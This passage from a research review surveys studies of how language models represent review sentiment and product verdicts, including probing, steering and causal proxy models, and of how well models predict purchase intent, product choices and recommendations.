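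One of the tests by Tigges and colleagues bears more directly on whether a model represents a particular person's attitude. In their mood stories, one character hates parties and another loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to complete "Jack feels very", where Jack is one of the two characters. The story contains as much liking as disliking, so its overall tone doesn't help, and the model has to identify Jack's attitude.

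The researchers patched in information from a version of the story with the attitudes reversed. This reduced Pythia's preference for the right mood by 38% when they patched only the opinion phrases, by 37% when they patched only the commas and full stops, and by 75% when they patched both. Pythia could therefore represent two people's attitudes separately, at least in very simple stories, and it stored much of the information at the punctuation.

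This is good evidence that the model links an attitude to its owner, but weaker evidence about the sentiment direction. The patches replaced everything those tokens passed on to later tokens, not just the sentiment direction. Perhaps the direction encodes only "good" or "bad", and the model separately selects the relevant clause. That arrangement could also handle the old-kettle review, which has two kettles instead of two partygoers.

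### Broader directions in newer models

Researchers have since found more general directions. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 support or oppose 175 statements about values, and took the direction along which its activations varied most. Steering the model along this direction also changed whether it classified news headlines as positive or negative. But the same direction was almost perfectly aligned (a correlation of 0.995) with one that separated true from false statements about alphabetical order. *The Value Axis* (2026) similarly describes a single axis that reflected both a model's trained preference for certain words and its confidence in a task.

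These results complicate any claim about reviews. If steering a model raises its predicted rating for a product, the steering may only have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, without improving its assessment of the product.

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single direction leaves out. GPT-4o wrote good and bad outcomes for 221 events, such as a restaurant announcing a changed reservation time clearly or confusingly. It wrote each outcome in eight styles, including formal, casual and suitable for children. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one.

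In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average differences pointed almost the same way in every style. But this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference. Part of the rest depended on style. Du and colleagues steered Llama along that part to make formal sentences casual, and a good outcome stayed good, or a bad one bad, in 98.7% of cases. So the models separate how formal a sentence is from whether the news is good. The experiment doesn't test whether they also separate pleased wording from a favourable verdict, because the wording became more negative whenever the outcome did.

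### How much a model relies on what a probe finds

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much models use such directions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a direction built from emotions lowered accuracy on film-review sentences by 5 to 37 points in three language models, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. However, the study measured the accuracy of a probe trained on the unaltered activations, not of the models' own answers, so it shows that the probe depended on the direction but not that the models did.

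Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, inside two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A probe that used only a tweet's scores on these eight directions identified its sentiment with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger. Removing the directions lowered the accuracy of each model's own answers on tweets by more than nine points.

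That comparison is misleading, though, because removing the emotion directions changes the activations far more than removing random ones does. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion component, so that both changes were the same size. This partial removal lowered performance on tweets by just 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random directions did. On film-review sentences the extra drop was about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance after correcting for multiple tests.

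The small numbers don't mean that the models ignored the information. Full removal changed 4.66% of the smaller model's activation energy (the squared length of the activations), compared with 0.77% for random directions. Energy grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the matched test removed only about

√(0.77 / 4.66) ≈ 41%

of the emotion component. For the larger model the figure is about 21%. Most of the component was still there, and the models could go on using it. The nine-point loss overstates what is special about emotion, and the matched test probably understates it. Either way, a probe with 90% accuracy had said little about how much the models relied on what it found.

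Khan and colleagues also tested the emotion scores on 20,000 Amazon product reviews by adding them to a classifier that already used the model's preference for "positive" or "negative". The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 0.3. For the larger model, the scores added almost no information beyond its answer.

### Giving each aspect its own place

None of these directions separates opinions of the food from opinions of the service. Wu and colleagues built models that do, called causal proxy models, and evaluated them on the edited restaurant reviews in CEBaB.

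They start with a classifier N, such as BERT fine-tuned to predict stars, and make a copy P. Further training teaches P to give the same predictions as N on ordinary reviews. It also reserves a block of P's activations for each aspect, which in BERT is 192 numbers at one layer. To train the service block, the researchers take a review x that criticises the service and an unrelated review s that praises it. They run P on x but copy in the service block from s, and adjust P until

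P(x, with the service block from s) ≈ N(x, edited to praise the service).

The transplanted block is the only sign P receives that the service has improved, so P has to keep its information about service there.

Wu and colleagues then measured how well P predicted the change in N's output after a person edited one aspect of a review. For BERT with ratings on a five-star scale, P's average error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method (0 would be perfect). P also predicted the ratings themselves about as well as N did.

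One reviewer complained about loud music and tasteless decorations but liked the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. In P, "loud" had the strongest negative effect through the noise block, and "friendly" and "waiters" had positive effects through the service block. "Delicious" also had a positive effect through the service block, which was wrong because it described the pasta. The same locations in the ordinary fine-tuned BERT showed no such division by topic.

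This shows that a model can store opinions of different aspects separately with little loss of accuracy, but not that models do so without being trained to. The ordinary BERT may have separated the aspects somewhere else, or may not have separated them at all.

### Causal probing

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-2 and Llama 2, which had received no such training. It aimed to find a direction for each aspect in these models and to check that the direction was the right one.

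Diners who praise the food often praise the service as well. Even if a researcher removes exactly the direction that represents opinion of the food, the rest of the representation still predicts that opinion, because it includes the opinion of the service. A researcher who kept removing directions until the opinion of the food could no longer be predicted would remove the opinion of the service too.

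To avoid this, Guerner and colleagues split each list of activations into the part along the chosen direction and the remainder, then combined parts from different texts at random. This removes the correlation between the two parts, so the researchers can measure what each contributes to the model's next word. They scored the split on four criteria, each with an ideal score of 1. The averages below also cover two grammatical features, the number (singular or plural) of English verbs and the gender of French adjectives.

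| Criterion | What a score of 1 would mean | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder reveals nothing about the feature | 0.64 |
| Encapsulation | The direction alone reveals everything about it | 0.50 |
| Containment | The direction carries no other information | 0.77 |
| Stability | The remainder keeps all the other information | 0.83 |

Guerner and colleagues found the directions with LEACE, a method Ravuru and Srivastava later applied to film reviews. By the first study's scores, a single direction holds roughly half of the relevant information, along with some irrelevant information. Correlations may have distorted LEACE's results, or the models may not store an aspect along one straight direction. Guerner and colleagues say it is hard to tell which.

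Their set-up also does not establish whether each direction is specific to one aspect, such as food or service. They added a prompt such as "The food was" to the end of each review and examined the activations just before the model produced an adjective. By then the model could have already retrieved the review's opinion of the food and converted it to a general "good" or "bad". If so, the directions for food and service might be nearly the same, and the four criteria would not reveal it.

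### A value attached to one option

The closest work on current models concerns tasks rather than products. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluative representations, which encode how favourable something is to the model, from descriptive ones. For example, representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They require that an evaluative representation predict the model's choices, change when the model's preferences change, and alter its choices when a researcher steers the model along it.

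Researchers offered the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 many pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict which tasks it favoured. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated at 0.87 with the preferences inferred from the model's choices. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose in line with the model's choices.

The steering experiment, which is the most relevant to reviews, added the direction at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A general shift toward pleasantness would have raised the value of both tasks equally, so the model must have attached the value to a particular option in the prompt.

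These are the model's own choices, whereas a sentiment model has to represent someone else's opinion. But the method would also apply to a review that compares two kettles. Steering at the words for the new kettle should raise the predicted rating, while steering at the words for the old one should lower it or leave it unchanged.

### What internal evidence of a verdict would look like

A representation of the verdict should be about the product under review, change when the product's fault changes, and stay the same when only the tone changes. These four invented reviews would test the last two properties.

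| | Happy wording | Unhappy wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle works | "I bought this on a glorious holiday. A kettle only has to boil water, and this one does." | "I bought this on a miserable holiday. A kettle only has to boil water, and this one does." |
| Kettle doesn't work | "I bought this on a glorious holiday. A kettle only has to boil water, and this one doesn't." | "I bought this on a miserable holiday. A kettle only has to boil water, and this one doesn't." |

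Suppose that a probe for the buyer's opinion gives each review a score a. Then

effect of the fault = ½ [(a_works, happy − a_fails, happy) + (a_works, unhappy − a_fails, unhappy)]

effect of the tone = ½ [(a_works, happy − a_works, unhappy) + (a_fails, happy − a_fails, unhappy)].

If the probe detects the reviewer's verdict, the first number should be large and the second close to zero. If it detects tone, the second will be large. To check that the score reflects the verdict on the new kettle, a researcher could add a sentence about the buyer's previous kettle and vary whether it worked. The score for the new kettle should hardly change.

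An intervention would then be needed to confirm that the model uses the direction the probe found. Patching that direction from a review of a working kettle into a review of a broken one should raise the predicted rating, but patching it from the review with the glorious holiday into the review with the miserable one should not. A stricter test would also vary the seriousness of the fault, since a dead heating element should change the rating more than a scratched lid.

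All of the reviews would have to make the verdict plain, because tone is fair evidence when a review is vague.

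## Tests that ask a model to judge products without a review

The most direct way to test whether a model has learned how people judge products is to leave out the review. Researchers describe a product, its price and its intended use, then ask the model whether people would want it. Without a reviewer's tone or verdict to rely on, the model must judge the product from the description.

These tests are suitable only for general language models. A classifier fine-tuned on reviews would return a rating for "steel kettle, 1.7 litres, boils in three minutes, £40", but it has never learned to rate specifications, so a poor rating would be weak evidence of how it reads reviews. Similarly, a chat model that chooses kettles well may still rely on tone when it reads a review.

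Leaving out the review doesn't remove tone completely, either. Sellers write most product descriptions, and a model could simply prefer the more enthusiastic one.

### Choosing between a standard and a premium product

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov tested 12 models on choices between a cheaper product and a better one in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe five versions of each of 100 products, such as a chef's knife, with price and quality rising together. The descriptions were similar in length and omitted brand names. Each question offered two neighbouring versions, usually with a reason for buying. Some reasons suggested pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, and others practicality, such as a routine replacement.

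The experiment tests a theory in which a buyer values a product at

value = a × quality − b × price

and chooses the version with the higher value. Buying for pleasure should raise a relative to b. Suppose a fancy jam costs £3 more than a plain one and scores 20 points higher for quality. Someone who sees jam as a luxury might value each point at 20p, which makes the extra quality worth £4, and buy the fancy jam. Someone who sees jam as a staple might value each point at 10p, which makes it worth only £2, and buy the plain one.

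All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the reason suggested pleasure, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. To find out whether the weight given to price and quality had changed, Sun and colleagues also varied each separately for the premium version, bringing the total to about 140,000 questions. The models responded sensibly to both. Doubling the premium version's relative price lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44 points.

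However, the weights seldom changed as the theory predicts. The researchers could measure them in ten models, which gives 50 combinations of model and type of reason. In 26% of these, a reason that suggested pleasure made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In 62% only one of these changes occurred, and in 12% neither did. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, both would have matched the theory in 25% of combinations. Mentioning a treat apparently pushed the models towards the premium version without consistently changing how they weighed price against quality.

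Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people use different decision mechanisms. They didn't give people the same questions, though, so the conclusion depends on the theory and on earlier experiments. To measure quality, they had GPT-5.4 score each description from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.96 with Claude's, and the researchers checked a tenth of the scores by hand. But a description could score high because the knife is better or only because the wording makes it sound better, so some of the 44-point effect may be a preference for appealing wording.

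### Brand and fashion

In July 2026, Lyu, Kim and colleagues reported an experiment that added information about a product's place in the market, rather than reasons concerning the buyer (*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*). They used 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that were not yet on sale. For each product, they wrote a plain description and five optional sentences, on brand prestige, mass-market appeal, fashionability, social approval and credibility. Each of 1,195 people rated the creativity of one product from 1 to 7, with or without one extra sentence. Six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated every version.

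The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' ratings by 0.01. People responded most to fashionability (0.33 points) and brand prestige (0.29). People and models did not differ significantly on social approval or credibility.

The models therefore seem to fail to capture something that affects people's judgements, but the effect on people was small and the study may exaggerate it. Lyu and colleagues excluded 305 participants who failed an attention check. To pass, participants who had seen an extra sentence had to identify it afterwards, so the analysis left out those who had paid it little attention. Creativity is also only part of a product's appeal, since someone may buy a fashionable lamp they find unoriginal.

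The flattering extra sentences raised people's ratings but not the model's. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that rated products by how positive the text sounded should have raised its ratings too.

### Recommending a product for a stated need

A model that gives shopping advice has to understand what the buyer needs and then choose a suitable product. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, November 2026) examines these steps separately and lists 19 ways in which advice can fail. For example, when a family needs a car with six seats, a model may misunderstand the request and record five, or it may record six correctly and still recommend a five-seat car.

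The researchers, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, gave seven models requests for cars, laptops and headphones that people had posted on Reddit in early 2019. In 149 of the car requests, the buyer required a particular transmission or drivetrain, such as four-wheel drive. Of the models' 3,129 recommendations for these buyers, 34 clearly broke the requirement. Half of the 34 came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus. But the researchers could determine whether a recommendation met the requirement in only 390 cases, so 34 is a minimum.

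One test of the choice itself had Llama-70B list up to 40 plausible products for each request and then pick one. The test compared the model's answers with the products Reddit users had named in reply.

| Product | Lists that included a product named on Reddit | Picks that matched, when the list included one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Laptops | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Headphones | 57.1% | 39.3% |

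Llama-70B could usually name a product that Reddit users had mentioned, but it usually picked something else. Those picks aren't necessarily mistakes, because several cars may suit the same family, the replies may contain bad advice, and the researchers' program also collected products that people had mentioned only to criticise. In a separate test, six models compared their own car recommendation with one from Reddit, without being told which was which. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the models preferred the Reddit car both times in only 1.9 to 6.5% of cases. The models mostly stood by their choices, but this doesn't show that the choices were good.

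In another test, four models read a request and chose from five products, one named in the replies and four popular alternatives. They picked the named product 46 to 62.5% of the time in the three Reddit categories. Hallak and colleagues then found that always picking the least popular product, without reading the request, would have beaten every model. A good score on this test, as on held-out reviews, need not come from good judgement.

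Another test used a shopping-search dataset that already had relevance labels. Given one product that matched a search exactly and three irrelevant ones, Claude picked the match 73.6% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Shortened product titles, wrong labels and unusable answers may explain some of the misses. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can find the kind of product a shopper asked for, not that it can judge the product's quality. None of these experiments included independent human judgements of the recommended products.

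### Simulated purchase intent

Market researchers often show people a proposed product and ask how likely they would be to buy it. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 57 such surveys on personal care products. A total of 9,300 people had answered the same surveys on a scale from 1 to 5.

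For each person, the researchers told the model that person's age, income and other known details, showed it the product and asked how likely it would be to buy. The model replied in a sentence or two. A separate program then compared the reply with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and turned the similarities into probabilities:

p(r) ∝ s_r − s_min

Here s_r is how similar the reply is to the statement for rating r, and s_min is the lowest of the five similarities. A reply such as "I'd probably buy it" might count mostly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

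The researchers correlated the models' average rating for each product with people's average, and expressed the result as a share of a ceiling set by people's ratings. They also measured how similar the spread of ratings was between models and people, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Model | How it gave its rating | Share of the ceiling | Similarity of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chose a number directly | 82% | 0.26 |
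| GPT-4o | Wrote a reply, then rated it | 85% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Reply compared with reference statements | 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same, with the best set of statements | 92% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The same, without personal details | 50% | 0.91 |

When GPT-4o had to choose a number, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The last row shows that a realistic spread of ratings can be misleading. Without personal details, Gemini gave almost every product a high rating, much as people did, but it became much worse at telling which products they preferred.

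Maier and colleagues call the ceiling test–retest reliability, although no participant took a survey twice. They split each survey's participants into random halves 2,000 times and correlated the product averages from the two halves. The ceiling therefore measures how well one group of participants predicts another. GPT-4o's averages had a correlation of about 0.72 with people's, which was about 90% of the ceiling, so the ceiling was roughly 0.80.

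A better model could exceed this ceiling. Both halves contain chance variation, but a model that knew the true average for every product would add none of its own. Its correlation with one half would be about

√0.80 ≈ 0.89,

or 112% of the ceiling. So 90% is a good result, though not as close to perfect as it sounds.

There are also reasons to expect lower scores on other surveys. The researchers tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. They work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and the personal care company Colgate-Palmolive, which could both benefit from cheap simulated surveys.

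Still, the models must have used something in the product descriptions. The researchers trained a conventional program on half of the surveys, using only personal details and each product's category, price tier and source. On the other half, this program reached 65% of the ceiling, while GPT-4o reached 88% without any training on the surveys. But the descriptions were sales pitches, so GPT-4o, and perhaps the buyers too, could have been judging either the product or the persuasiveness of the pitch.

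### Averages, individuals and reasons

A model can predict average ratings without being able to predict what a particular person thinks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* describes 19 studies in which models received real people's answers to more than 500 questions and then imitated those people. The models' new answers correlated with the people's own at only 0.20 on average. *Synthetic Personalities (2026)* reports a correlation of 0.59 for its best method on a German household survey. Neither result is mainly about products, and the gap between them is hard to interpret because the questions differed.

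*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins (2026)* has a more suitable design. On two occasions, the same people answered 40 purchase questions, such as whether they would buy 30 pouches of fruit juice for $9.43. This true retest lets researchers compare a model's errors with each person's inconsistency. The answers come from a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500 (2025)*. Tigre and Souto (2026) examined simulated answers to its pricing questions in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* They found no failure for the sample as a whole but did not consider the answers reliable enough for particular subgroups.

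A model that predicts which toothpaste most people prefer has learned something about how buyers judge toothpaste, even if it can't predict what any one buyer will say. A more serious worry than missing individual opinions is that the model might get the average preference right for the wrong reasons.

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, used a survey of 94 women in India. Each woman rated three proposed sunscreens from 1 to 5 and explained her ratings. A simple statistical model that used facts about the women and the products missed their ratings by 0.86 points on average. Adding the women's own reasons reduced the error to 0.63.

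The researchers then had a language model predict the reasons without seeing the women's answers. On 30 difficult cases, the error was 2.28 points with the predicted reasons, 1.28 with the women's real reasons and 1.76 with no reasons. The language model tended to repeat the advertisement, which is similar to following a reviewer's tone, except that the tone is the seller's. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a model might list "natural" as an attraction because the advertisement presented it as one.

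The evidence is limited because there are only thirty cases, the researchers chose them for their difficulty, and both researchers work for Kairosity, a company with an interest in the subject. The women also explained their ratings after giving them, so their reasons may partly be justifications, which would make the reasons unusually good predictors of the ratings. Models also don't always repeat the pitch. In the personal care surveys, one simulated buyer's response included the words "not sure I buy all that 'microbiome' talk".

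### Products the model may already know

A model's training data may include thousands of reviews of a famous car. If a test names that car, the model can repeat the reviewers' opinions, which the test was meant to exclude, instead of judging the car. The studies differ in how well they guard against this and in how much they depend on other models.

| Study | Could the model know the products? | Standard of comparison | Work done by other models |
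|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Unlikely: invented versions, no brands | A theory of human choice | Wrote the products and scored their quality |
| Lyu and colleagues | Less likely: not yet on sale | People's average ratings | None in the ratings |
| Hallak and colleagues | Yes: real, often popular products | Reddit replies, product facts, search labels | Some of the checks for errors |
| Maier and colleagues | Unlikely: proposed products | People's average ratings and their spread | Turned replies into ratings |
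| Pandey and Jajoo | Unlikely: proposed products | Individual ratings and reasons | Sorted the women's reasons into categories |

Even when a product is new, a model may be helped by reviews of older ones. Maier and colleagues suspect their method worked because the models were trained on many discussions and reviews of similar products. Relying on similar products is less of a problem than recalling reviews of the same product, since people also judge a new toothpaste by the ones they have used.

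Predicting an outcome that hasn't happened yet is a stricter test. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, draft of February 2026) used 30 technology projects that launched on Kickstarter after the models' training data ended. While fundraising was still under way, the models compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more money. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74 with the final result. The correlations for the human forecasters, who were managers and trained investors, ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

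Gemini can't have memorized the fundraising results. But with only 30 projects, the margin of error around 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and choosing the best of many models after the results are known inflates its score. The money a project raises also depends on its publicity and its founders' following, so the test is evidence about predicting demand more than about judging quality.

*TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing judgement from a product's properties alone. For pairs of plant-based foods, a model had to predict which one tasters had found more like the meat or dairy product it imitates. It could use ingredients, nutrition facts and photographs, which convey little tone. The best of several systems was right for 66.1% of pairs, about the same as the median taster's 65.0% agreement with the panel. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers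 estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was 82.5%. A model might still recognise a food from its ingredients or photograph, and a food can resemble meat or dairy without being good to eat.

Altering a product's specifications would test whether a model relies on memorized reviews or the seller's tone. A researcher could take the description of a popular kettle and change its boiling time from three minutes to twelve. A model that remembered the reviews, or responded only to the enthusiastic wording, would still recommend it. The researcher could also write each version in both a flat and an enthusiastic style, and vary the buyer. The model should recommend a small, light kettle to someone with weak wrists but not to a family of six. People would need to judge the same versions, so that the right answers came from buyers and not from another model.
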